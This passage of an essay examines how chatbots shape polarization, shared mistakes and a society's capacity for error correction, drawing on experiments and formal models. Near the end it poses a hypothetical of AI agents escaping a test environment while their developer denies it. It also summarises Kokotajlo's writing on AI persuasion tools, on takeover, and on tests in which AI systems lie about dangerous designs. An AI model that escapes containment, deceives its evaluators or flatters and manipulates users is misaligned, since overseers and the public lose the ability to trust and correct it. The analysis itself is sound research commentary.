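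This conflicts less with Conlon and Schwardmann's results than it appears to. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, so neither team found that an ordinary chatbot pushes people apart. Their results differ for chatbots told to be more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann found no net effect on the thirty decisions, while Rathje and colleagues found that political attitudes became more extreme, which they attribute to a one-sided presentation of facts. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot still devoted nearly a quarter of its considerations to the other side, which may have offset its flattery.

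The teams also seem to disagree about whether people want flattery, but they compared different things. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that challenged them, and thought the agreeable one was unbiased. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose between a chatbot that already flattered them and one that flattered them more. People may like about as much agreement as they now get. A company would then have little reason to add more, but could lose users by removing what is there.

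Research on personal quarrels should be read with the same care. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to repair a conflict. But as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the experiments compared sycophantic AI with an AI designed not to flatter. They show that sycophantic advice was worse than critical advice, but not whether it was worse than no advice.

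Researchers can also instruct a chatbot to moderate people's views. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested this with 811 Americans, who discussed support for Ukraine with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version had fact-checked arguments and instructions to move people toward the middle of a seven-point scale. The other, used as the control, had instructions to leave people more confident in their initial opinion. The first version reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with the control, and the effect was still significant a month later, but part of the difference may come from the control's instructions. In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and with a page listing the same arguments. All three reduced polarization by about 10 points.

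Moderate opinions are not necessarily accurate. In the Ukraine experiment, the midpoint was to keep American support at its current level. A chatbot that moved everyone to that position would have reduced polarization even if that level was a mistake.

### The same lean for everyone

AI-written text can shift people's opinions even when its slant is unrelated to their own views and it doesn't argue for a position. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some people read text from Wikipedia. Others read a summary that GPT-4o wrote either by default or with instructions to take a liberal or a conservative perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate.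 Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion afterward |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The default summary moved the average 0.1 points in the liberal direction. This shift is the constant c in the algebra, and it need not change the gap between groups. The effect was too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, so the experiment can't rule out a modest change in the gap. The liberal summary moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative summary had a clear effect only on conservatives, moving them 0.17 points to the right, so it probably widened the gap.

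PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes a similar result for conversations. Participants discussed obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, with a chatbot they didn't know might be biased, and tended to move toward its bias. Most people have no firm opinion on such subjects, which makes them easier to influence.

*AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the history experiment, suggests that the effect could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. On a single question, each repeat should have less effect, because someone who keeps averaging her opinion with the same answer has less distance left to move each time. But GPT-4o also gave liberal accounts of many similar events, so small shifts could add up across subjects.

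Small shifts can also grow as people influence one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models polish or draft social media posts from people's own texts. Told to preserve the meaning, the models still nudged the texts in consistent directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The researchers then worked out what would happen on a network where AI edits everyone's posts. In the simplest version of their model, editing turns an opinion x, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), into

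mx + (1 − m)ν,

where ν is the position the AI pulls toward, and 1 − m is the strength of the pull. Each person's next opinion is a mix of the one she started with and the edited opinions she reads.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the AI pulls each post a tenth of the way toward 1, and people weight their starting opinion at 20% and what they read at 80%. A single edit changes 0.5 to 0.55. People who read the edited posts then shift a little and write slightly more favourable posts, which the AI also edits. Opinions settle at about 0.64, so the total shift is nearly three times the shift from a single edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everyone and never changes his mind. They assume m is below 1, so in this version the edits can only pull opinions toward ν and can't exaggerate the differences between people.

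### When AI helps people talk to each other

Evidence from Reddit suggests that chatbots have made political comments more partisan but also more polite. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers rated each comment's politics by comparing its wording with speeches in Congress. After the release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, enough to move a typical member of either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less toxic, enough to move a typical comment into roughly the least toxic fifth.

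Wang and colleagues used features such as length and predictability to identify comments that people had probably written with AI. Those comments were more likely to echo the post they replied to. This reduced disagreement when the post came from the other side, but it reinforced shared views when the post came from the commenter's own side, and the second effect was larger. Polarization increased mainly among people who rarely commented, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI. Toxicity fell even in comments that people had apparently written themselves, so the change in tone may have spread from AI-assisted comments.

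This differs from Conlon and Schwardmann's result partly because people used the AI for a different task. In that experiment it helped them make a decision, and so it raised considerations on both sides, whereas on Reddit it helped people write replies, which usually make one point. People may have posted more partisan comments without changing their beliefs. The method could also exaggerate the change, because AI tends to write formal prose, which may resemble speeches in Congress more closely than an ordinary comment does. Wang and colleagues ran several checks for other causes, such as the 2022 midterm elections, but access to ChatGPT was not randomly assigned among Reddit users.

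AI can also affect who talks to whom. *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) describes an experiment in which 557 people discussed controversial topics online in groups of two to four and could change groups after each round. Some had no AI. For others, GPT-4o suggested messages that either expressed only the participant's own position or also took account of what the rest of the group thought. People used the suggestions heavily and sent 96% of those they used unedited.

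When the suggestions took the group into account, people ended up in more politically mixed groups than without AI. When the suggestions expressed only the participant's own position, the groups drifted further apart, although the main measure of clustering did not change significantly. Participants changed their own position in only 6.4% of cases, so a study that recorded only opinions would have found almost no effect and missed the change in which opinions people would hear next.

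### The case for small effects

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, the political scientists Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez expect AI to have little effect on public opinion and argue that it is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to change how they understand politics. They expect larger effects elsewhere, for example on groups with few resources, which can now produce political material cheaply, and on countries whose governments build official narratives into AI.

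Several of the results above fit this view. A page of text moved people as much as Walter's chatbot did, standard models had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, and a default history summary moved opinion by a tenth of a point. People's opinions also barely moved in *Beyond One-Way Influence*.

Effects also shrink when researchers average them over the whole population. Suppose conversations with AI narrow the gap between the parties by 0.22 standard deviations among people who use chatbots for election information, and have no effect on anyone else. If 8% of each party uses chatbots this way, as Pew Research Center's figure for all adults suggests, the gap in the whole population narrows by less than 0.02. If 40% does, the highest estimate, it narrows by 0.09. The same arithmetic applies if the conversations widen the gap.

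This view has some historical support, since researchers found that radio and filter bubbles both had smaller effects than critics had feared. But Gitlin's objection to the early media studies applies here too. An experiment that compares opinions before and after one conversation can't detect an influence that takes years. Averages can also hide effects on the minority who talk to a chatbot every day, and people who never use one may still read posts and articles that AI helped to write. The short experiments are consistent with Nyhan and colleagues' prediction, but they haven't tested the part about lasting change.

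### A long experiment that could decide

To decide between these positions, researchers would need to follow people through a year of ordinary chatbot use, preferably one with an election. They could randomly assign existing chatbot users to one of four groups. The first would keep the ordinary product with memory on, and the second would use it with memory off. The third would get a version trained to raise the most important facts that a user has left out. The fourth would use web search without AI summaries for politics and news, but keep the chatbot for everything else.

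Every month, the researchers would ask everyone about their positions on issues, their feelings toward the other party, and facts that are already known or will become known during the year. They could then calculate the four quantities: the spread of opinion, the distance between groups, the correlation of errors, and accuracy. They would also need to assign whole circles of friends or small towns to the same condition, because an experiment on scattered individuals would miss effects that spread through conversation.

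The study would have to be large. Suppose the researchers compare two of the groups, each split evenly between the two sides of an issue, and measure the gap between the sides in standard deviations of opinion within a side. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 in that gap, they would need about 3,100 people. To detect a change of 0.05, they would need about 50,000, or fewer if they questioned the same people repeatedly. They would need more if they assigned whole towns to the groups instead of individuals. Facebook's experiments in 2020 included about 23,000 people, so a study on this scale is possible if an AI company cooperates.

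If people with memory on moved further apart than people with it off, personalization would be dividing them. If both chatbot groups converged more than the search group and began to make the same factual mistakes, that would support the fear of homogenization. If they converged but made fewer mistakes, that would support Matthews and Williams. If the four groups still looked alike after a year, Nyhan and colleagues would have much better evidence than they have now.

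## What a society needs in order to notice its mistakes

To correct an error, someone has to detect and report it, other people have to believe the report, and someone has to act on it. A society that is right about most things can still be slow to notice its mistakes. So even if a year-long experiment found that chatbots left people with fewer false beliefs, it would not show whether people could still find the false beliefs that remained.

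An essay on AI and bureaucracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives an extreme example of a failure to notice mistakes. In Maoist China, provincial statistics regularly overstated harvests. This led the central government to take the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. The mistake was easy to detect, since villagers almost certainly noticed how little grain they had left, but the capital received false reports.

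### What 101 people can find out

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem that helps distinguish being right from noticing mistakes. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem assumes that voters are competent (each is more likely to be right than wrong) and independent (one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely). Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer.

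Suppose 101 people vote on whether the tariffs destroyed more jobs than they created, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they all ask the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, and adopt its answer. Each person is much more accurate, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time, and when the chatbot is wrong, all 101 people vote for the wrong answer.

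The last row of the table describes a group in which 50 people adopt the chatbot's answer and 51 make up their own minds.

| | Majority is right | People who disagree when the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 101 independent voters | 98% | about 49 |
| Everyone follows one chatbot | 90% | 0 |
| 50 follow it, 51 stay independent | 90% | about 31 |

The mixed group votes no more accurately than the group in which everyone follows the chatbot, because the 50 followers need only one other person to agree with them. But it has a much better chance of noticing a mistake. About 31 of its 51 independent voters disagree with the chatbot when it is wrong, compared with about 20 when it is right. If the group reconsiders a question whenever most of these voters reject the chatbot's answer, it will reconsider about 93% of the chatbot's mistakes and only about 7% of its correct answers.

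Each independent voter is right 60% of the time but could be right 90% of the time by following the chatbot. Someone who wants to know whether a medicine is safe for her should probably take the more accurate answer. But if everyone follows the chatbot on public questions, nobody is left to notice when it is wrong.

Real groups are less reliable than the theorem suggests. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that competence and independence are in tension, partly because people often become competent by reading the same good sources and then share those sources' mistakes. They accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable but reject the conclusion that a huge group is practically infallible. In the example, a majority of 1,001 independent voters would almost never be wrong, but if all 1,001 followed the chatbot, the majority would still be wrong 10%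 of the time.

Independence doesn't help if most people are wrong. If each of the 101 voters had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and the voters would do much better by following the chatbot.

### Mill's case for dissent

In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill describes what a society loses when it silences dissent. He points out that a silenced opinion may be true. People who suppress it because they are certain it is false treat their certainty as proof, although earlier generations were just as certain of things that turned out to be wrong. More often, he thinks, each side has part of the truth, and the accepted view needs its opponents to supply the rest.

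Mill also defends dissent when the accepted view is completely true. Someone who has never heard a serious objection to it doesn't know why it is true, and holds it as a prejudice. Mill thinks our confidence in any belief should rest on everyone having been free to refute it and nobody having managed to. By that standard, a unanimous vote by 101 people who all consulted the same chatbot is weak evidence, since none of them tried to refute its answer.

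Mill didn't want people to disagree forever. He expected the number of settled questions to grow as knowledge improved, and thought this was mostly a good thing. But he wanted teachers to find some substitute for the opponents that a settled truth no longer has. A chatbot could be a good substitute because it can argue against almost any position on request, though the user has to think of asking. It doesn't meet another of Mill's requirements, that people hear arguments from those who actually believe them and will defend them as well as they can.

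*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* applies Mill's argument to AI systems that judge what is true. To know that such a system works, its developers need to know that the claims it rejects are false. That requires a reliable way of judging claims, which is what they built the system to provide. They can check a small sample by hand, but they depend on public argument to find most of the other mistakes.

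Developers could train the system to follow expert consensus, which is roughly what Williams expects chatbots to do. The paper objects that voters are rarely divided over the facts on which experts agree most firmly, such as that the sun is a star. On harder questions, experts may change their minds or accept a common position for practical reasons while still doubting it. The paper therefore prefers many human intermediaries who check one another, with AI as one more participant. It doesn't assume free speech will always expose falsehoods, and it warns that teaching citizens to spot misinformation themselves may ask too much of them.

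### How a community can stop looking too soon

Mill gives no way to calculate how much disagreement a society needs, or for how long. Philosophers of science have tried to do this with a model that Kevin Zollman adapted from economics in 2007. In the model, scientists choose between a familiar method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method she thinks is better, shares her results with some of the others, and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Only trials of the new method produce evidence about it, so if everyone gives it up, the group stays with the old method even if the new one is better.

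Suppose the old treatment for a disease cures half of patients and the new one cures either 60% or 40%. The true figure is 60%, but two doctors are each only 60% sure that the new treatment is better. Each tries it on ten patients. One has bad luck and cures three, while the other cures six. The odds that the new treatment is better rise by a factor of 1.5 with every cure and fall by the same factor with every failure.

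If the doctors share their results at once, they see nine cures and eleven failures. Both become 40% confident in the new treatment and go back to the old one for good. If they don't share their results, his confidence falls to 23% and he gives up, but hers rises to 77% and she continues. If she then cures 30 of her next 50 patients and shows him all her records, his confidence rises to 97%.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman found the same trade-off in simulations. Communities in which scientists shared results with only a few others took longer to agree, but more often agreed on the better method. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he compared this with the history of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall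 and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists can help by continuing to test an unpopular idea. But if they also communicate little, they may keep disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that less communication helps mainly when learning is hard, for example when the two methods are nearly equal and each study is small, so the earlier results don't mean that less communication is usually better. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2023), Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor weigh ways to keep scientists working on several approaches. Hiding results or encouraging stubbornness has obvious drawbacks. Funders can instead pay some scientists to pursue a less popular approach while everyone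 still shares what they find.

Social pressure can also stop people from testing an idea. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) uses the same kind of model but adds scientists who want to act like their colleagues. This desire to conform made groups worse at finding the truth under almost all the conditions the researchers tried. A scientist who privately believes in the new method but uses the old one to fit in produces no evidence that could change anyone's mind.

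If every doctor asks the same chatbot about a new treatment, they all hear the same early results at the same time. Those results are usually right, and patients benefit when doctors learn about them quickly. The danger is greatest when thin early evidence is misleading and a confident summary leads everyone to stop testing.

### When evidence does not travel

The doctor who continued could correct her colleague only because he believed her records. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, changed the model so that people trust evidence less when it comes from someone who disagrees with them. In one version, the formula for a person's new belief simplifies to

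(1 − md) × the belief she would reach with full trust + md × her old belief.

Here d is the distance, from 0 to 1, between her confidence and the other person's, and m is how quickly trust falls as that distance grows. When md is 1 or more, she ignores the evidence.

By the time the successful doctor shows her records, she is more than 99% sure of the new treatment and her colleague is 23% sure, so d is about 0.77. If m is 0, he trusts her fully and rises to 97%. If m is 1, he rises only to 40%, although more evidence could persuade him later. If m is 2, he stays at 23% however many patients she cures, so the early separation that kept the new treatment from being abandoned becomes permanent.

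O'Connor and Weatherall ran simulations with 2 to 20 scientists who could all see one another's results. When trust did not depend on agreement, every group reached a consensus, usually the right one. When trust did depend on agreement, 50% of all runs ended in lasting polarization, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the worse method. The researchers warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the simulation's settings. The more reliable finding is that greater distrust made polarization more likely and left more scientists believing in the worse method. Distrust too weak to cause lasting polarization still typically made agreement take two or three times as long.

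Their real-world example is Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Most physicians doubt that it persists after a short course of antibiotics, while a minority prescribe long courses for what they call chronic Lyme. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies. But some in the majority think the minority are quacks, and some in the minority think industry influences the majority, so each side discounts the other's evidence.

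Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) models people who hold beliefs about several questions and trust others according to how much they agree on all of them. These people can split into factions that disagree on every question, even when the questions are unrelated. For example, a voter who distrusts a doctor because of her politics may come to reject her evidence on vaccines.

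A chatbot that people on both sides trusted could help a society notice its mistakes, because it could give each side the other's evidence without an opponent delivering it. A partisan reputation could interfere with this, as Grok's did in Renault and colleagues' experiment.

### Rules for a productive argument

On Wikipedia, people with opposing politics have to agree on a text. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied the editors of about 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics by comparing how much the editor had written in articles about American liberalism and in articles about American conservatism. They used an algorithm to rate the quality of the articles on a six-point scale.

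Articles by politically mixed teams tended to be better than articles by moderates or by people from one side. The association was strongest for politics, but it also appeared for social issues and science. For political articles, a one-unit increase in the variance of the editors' politics multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19. Politics was scored from −1 to +1, so one unit of variance is the difference between a team of pure centrists and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size, taken at face value, raises the odds by about 12%.

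Each Wikipedia article has a "talk page" where editors argue about what it should contain. Mixed teams argued more, but less abusively. They covered a narrower range of topics and described them in more varied language. They also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. One editor the researchers surveyed described an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality, but admitted that it had improved the article.

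Shi and colleagues think the result depends on how Wikipedia works. It has one article on each topic, so someone who wants to change what readers learn about climate change has to deal with the editors who disagree. Both sides can appeal to Wikipedia's policies. If that fails, moderators can reverse edits, lock a page or ban people. Balance also seems to matter, because arguments were more bitter and often ended in bans when a lone editor challenged a like-minded group.

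The study has two important weaknesses. Editors choose which articles to work on, so people who seek out mixed teams may be better at working with opponents. The algorithm also rates an article by features of its content, not by whether its claims are true, so it could rate a well-organized article with many references highly even if the article repeats a common mistake.

Formal rules are not enough if one side controls their enforcement. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the Wikipedias in Serbo-Croatian languages. A group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for years, though it ran on the same software as the others. The Serbian Wikipedia had editors with a wider mix of political views, which the study describes as one of that Wikipedia's strengths.

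A private conversation with a chatbot has no equivalent of a Wikipedia talk page. If a user gets ChatGPT to change its answer about the tariffs, the next person who asks may still get the original one. The two users have no shared text to argue over, and neither can see the other's objection.

### An AI that learns from the people it informs

Chatbots, much like Wikipedia, combine what many people know into one text. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when this brings people closer to the truth. Each person in the model starts with one piece of imperfect evidence about some quantity, and the best possible estimate is the average of all this evidence. In every round, people replace their estimates with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to. They eventually agree, but the people with the largest audiences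 have too much influence on the result. The learning gap is the distance between this consensus and the best possible estimate.

The researchers then add an AI that learns from what people believe. Its estimate in each round is

ρ × its previous estimate + (1 − ρ) × a weighted average of people's current beliefs.

A high ρ means the AI updates slowly. Each person gives some weight to the AI's estimate and the rest to the people she listens to.

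Suppose 200 people in a city and 100 in the countryside estimate how many jobs the tariffs created. The city people's evidence averages 100,000 and the country people's averages zero, so the best estimate is about 66,700. Everyone is five times as likely to listen to any given member of their own group as to any given member of the other. If they only talk to one another, they settle on about 75,900, because country people hear more from the city than city people hear from the countryside. The learning gap, which is the difference between that figure and the best estimate, is about 9,200 jobs.

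The table shows the learning gap, calculated from the researchers' formula, after adding an AI that gives every person's belief the same weight. The AI is either fast (ρ = 0.2) or slow (ρ = 0.9). In the first column, everyone gives the AI a weight of 20%. In the second, city people give it 5% and country people 90%.

| | Both groups rely on the AI equally | Mainly country people rely on it |
|---|---|---|
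| No AI | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Fast-updating AI | 5,500 | 12,800 |
| Slow-updating AI | 2,300 | 5,700 |

The fast AI helps in the first case but does harm in the second. When country people rely on it heavily, they nearly abandon their own evidence. The AI then trains on their new beliefs, which are mostly copies of its earlier answers, so what they originally knew has less and less influence. The slow AI does better because it keeps more of its first estimate, which it formed before it had influenced anyone.

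Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups of unequal size that mostly listen to their own members. They assume that developers don't know exactly how divided society is or how much each group relies on AI. A choice of training weights is robust if it reduces the learning gap throughout a range of such conditions. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, no range of training weights is robust, but if it updates more slowly, some ranges are.

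When people rely on the AI only a little, giving the minority extra weight helps if the groups are moderately segregated, but it overcorrects if they already mix freely and fails if they hardly talk to each other. Giving the majority too much weight, which means more than 80% in the city and country example, always makes things worse.

It isn't clear whether real chatbots count as fast or slow. The Knight essay points out that companies update leading language models infrequently because training them is so expensive, while the models behind advertising and social media change much more quickly. But companies can change a chatbot's hidden instructions at any time. A chatbot that searches the web can also read what people wrote the same day, and they may have used a chatbot to help write it.

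Slow updating would be a bad rule if it applied to everything a chatbot learns. In the model, all the evidence arrives at the start, so the AI loses nothing by keeping an old estimate. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, people and the AI keep making new measurements. A chatbot that updated slowly on everything in the spring of 2020 would have kept repeating the early advice against masks. Developers should therefore make a chatbot update slowly on opinions it may have influenced, but quickly on new measurements.

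People in the Acemoglu model also always end up agreeing. The learning gap measures how wrong they are, but since they all agree, nobody is left to notice the mistake. An AI could reduce the gap and still remove the last dissenters.

### Specialized sources and flattering ones

In the same model, several local AI systems that each specialize in one topic do better than a single global system. Suppose doctors have evidence about a disease and farmers have evidence about soil. The local system for each topic trains only on people with evidence about that topic, and those people rely on the system more than others do. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the local systems reduce the learning gap on both topics, compared with having no AI. They also prove that replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

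The global system does worse because it uses one set of training weights for every subject. If doctors get 70% of the weight and farmers get 30%, doctors supply 70% of its first answer about the disease, but farmers supply only 30% of its first answer about soil. Giving farmers more weight improves the answer about soil but worsens the one about the disease.

This follows partly from how the researchers define a global system. A real chatbot could give more weight to medical journals when someone asks about a disease and to agricultural research when someone asks about soil. It would then behave more like a collection of local systems, even if one company ran it. The theorem is an argument against giving everyone's opinion the same weight on every subject, but it doesn't prove that a society needs many AI companies.

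The specialized system for the disease learns from doctors and gives a farmer the same answer as anyone else, whereas a flattering chatbot repeats the farmer's own opinion to him with better arguments. A partisan chatbot is more like the flattering chatbot than the specialized system, because being a Republican or a Democrat doesn't give a person first-hand evidence about the tariffs. A customs broker or a factory manager may have some, whatever her party. People can learn something when specialized sources disagree, but when two flattering chatbots disagree, their users learn only that they started with different views.

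### What would help chatbots

Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which a chatbot may adapt its style, tone and level of detail to the user but must give everyone the same facts. On politically sensitive topics, it may adapt its answers only if it is open about what it is doing and the user has control. Bounded personalization would stop a chatbot from telling two neighbours different things about the same registration deadline, but the chatbot could still mislead them by choosing which truths to mention, as the factual flatterer does in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Gârbacea lists emphasis among the things a chatbot may adapt, but on a question such as the tariffs, emphasis can determine what the user concludes. A stricter rule would require the chatbot to include the strongest evidence against the user's view, however it phrases the rest.

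Bounded personalization also does little about shared mistakes. If everyone gets the same facts and one fact is wrong, everyone is in the same position as the 101 people who followed one chatbot. Gârbacea recognizes that uniform answers are risky too, and wants systems to expose people to diverse views and challenge their beliefs. The paper doesn't test whether this would work.

Another proposal is for chatbots to show where their sources disagree. In the mixed group of 101, the useful signal was the number of independent people who rejected the chatbot's answer. A chatbot could give readers a similar signal by telling them, for example, that four of six studies found the tariffs reduced employment, and why the other two did not. Readers could then judge how settled the question is and look into the reason for the disagreement.

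This works only if the chatbot can tell real disagreement from noise. About 20 of the 101 people disagreed with the chatbot in the example even when it was right, so the existence of dissenters is weak evidence that it is wrong. A chatbot that always presents two sides could make a settled question look open, as some already do with conspiracy theories. The chatbot also has to check where its sources got their information, so that ten articles based on the same government press release count as one source and two based on separate surveys count as two. It may still miss unusual objections, because Kim and colleagues found that language models often miss arguments that only one person has made. Links to the original sources would at least let readers look for what the chatbot left out.

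Several independently trained models would provide another kind of check. If three chatbots are each right 90% of the time, comparing their answers helps more when they share fewer mistakes.

| | Majority of the three is right | All three are wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| No shared causes of error | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| Half of each chatbot's errors have a shared cause | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| All errors are shared | 90% | 10% |

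If a user asks three chatbots that are each wrong on one question in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on only one question in a thousand. When just one or two are wrong, the user can see that the answers disagree and look further. If half of each chatbot's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same mistaken web pages, all three will be wrong together on about one question in twenty, and the user will see no disagreement. Three companies that train on much the same text may therefore give less protection than two that use different evidence. Researchers could measure shared errors by collecting questions that one chatbot got wrong and checking how often the others made the same mistake, since agreement on correct answers doesn't show whether chatbots share errors.

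Separate models also help only if people compare them. If Republicans use one model, Democrats use another and each side distrusts the other's, the result is the kind of disagreement O'Connor and Weatherall describe, where evidence exists but doesn't persuade anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues leave multiple global systems to future research, so we can't tell from their results how much a second or third system would add.

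Even when AI models are good, a society needs some people who collect evidence without them, though not many. Suppose a million people follow a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and eleven independent investigators are each right 80% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, there is about a 99% chance that a majority of the investigators will reject its answer. They could be reporters, government statisticians or doctors who keep their own records. Each would be less accurate than the chatbot, so an employer who looked only at individual accuracy might replace them with it.

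## Noticing mistakes about AI itself

People increasingly learn about AI from AI, so a society that relies on chatbots also needs a way to notice when its beliefs about them are wrong. The most important mistakes are those that change what people do. A government that underestimates what AI systems can do may not prepare for an attack that uses them, and one that trusts a false safety claim may allow the release of a dangerous product. A company may miss signs that its own system is misbehaving. The public may dismiss a real risk, or be alarmed by a false one and then be less likely to believe the next warning.

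### One false claim in two societies

Suppose a company tells the public that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can't get out of the closed computer environment where it tests them. The claim is false, and the evidence is in the company's activity logs.

In a fragmented society, someone will probably see the problem. Some people distrust the company, their chatbots encourage their suspicions, and they go looking for evidence. An engineer who finds it in the logs knows that at least one camp will listen to her, though she may hesitate to help that camp's cause. Once she speaks publicly, people who already distrusted the company believe her, while its admirers' chatbots tell them she has a grudge. As in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, people give little weight to evidence from the other side. If fixing the problem requires a law that both camps support, it won't get fixed.

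In a homogenized society, fewer people look for the mistake. Journalists and officials ask chatbots whether the agents can escape, get the company's own claim in reply, and see no reason to investigate. The engineer may ask a chatbot about the odd entries in her logs and be told they are probably harmless. If she reports them anyway and chatbots present her report as credible, nearly everyone soon believes it and the government can act with broad support, but almost nobody believes it if chatbots call it unfounded.

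The table gives an illustrative chance of success for each step. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the chance of correcting the mistake is the product of all four.

| | Fragmentation | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the problem | 90% | 30% |
| That person reports it | 80% | 60% |
| People believe the report | 30% | 90% |
| Action follows | 60% | 90% |
| All four steps succeed | 13% | 15% |

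With these numbers the two societies do about equally badly, but they need different remedies. In the fragmented society, guaranteeing that someone sees the problem raises the total only from 13% to 14%, while doubling the chance that people believe the report raises it to 26%. In the homogenized society, guaranteeing that people believe the report raises the total only from 15% to 16%, while doubling the chance that someone sees the problem raises it to 29%. Hiring more inspectors would therefore help the homogenized society much more than the fragmented one.

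### A point of no return before any takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting project AI 2027, argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) that a society could lose its chance to control AI long before anything like a takeover. He described tools such as chatbots retrained to promote an ideology and "coaches" that tell a speaker how to win over a particular listener. He expected these tools to improve gradually but somewhat faster than people's defences, so societies would slowly get worse at reasoning together.

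Kokotajlo thought that even a small decline would matter, because a society that is worse at noticing and solving problems in general will be worse at noticing and solving problems with AI. He also argued that the important date is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may be well before any AI system takes control. Suppose a dangerous system will exist in 2035 unless countries sign an agreement that takes three years to negotiate, so negotiations must start by 2032. If by 2029 people are so divided that no warning could persuade enough of them, and they stay that way, countries lose their chance in 2029, although people at the time would notice only bad politics.

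The argument is weak where it assumes that they stay that way. Societies have recovered from periods of propaganda and sectarian hatred, so worse reasoning is a point of no return only if it outlasts the time left to act. Kokotajlo labelled his essay speculation. He did not expect a massive decline, and he gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

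He also predicted "fewer, more powerful ideologies" with fewer internal splits, rather than many small bubbles, because large ideologies have more money and data to build persuasion tools. This is closer to one answer per party, as in the earlier tariff example, than to one answer per person. Such a society could have both weaknesses in the table. Few people in each camp would look for its mistakes, and the camp would not believe outsiders who found them.

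### The split internet, forecast and actual

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) turns the idea into a year-by-year story. In its version of 2026, a few very large filter bubbles are replacing many small ones, partly because small companies find it cheaper to use Google's models, which have censorship and propaganda built in, than to train their own. The internet in the story is divided into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions, and many Western governments are gridlocked.

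In the story's version of 2025, researchers find that in certain tests some AI systems press a button to kill all humans, or lie about how dangerous a proposed AI design is. The public isn't shocked and nobody heeds the warning, because researchers can also set up tests in which AI systems refuse to press the button, or explain that Islam is true. If tests can produce almost any behaviour, people can find a result to support whatever they already think.

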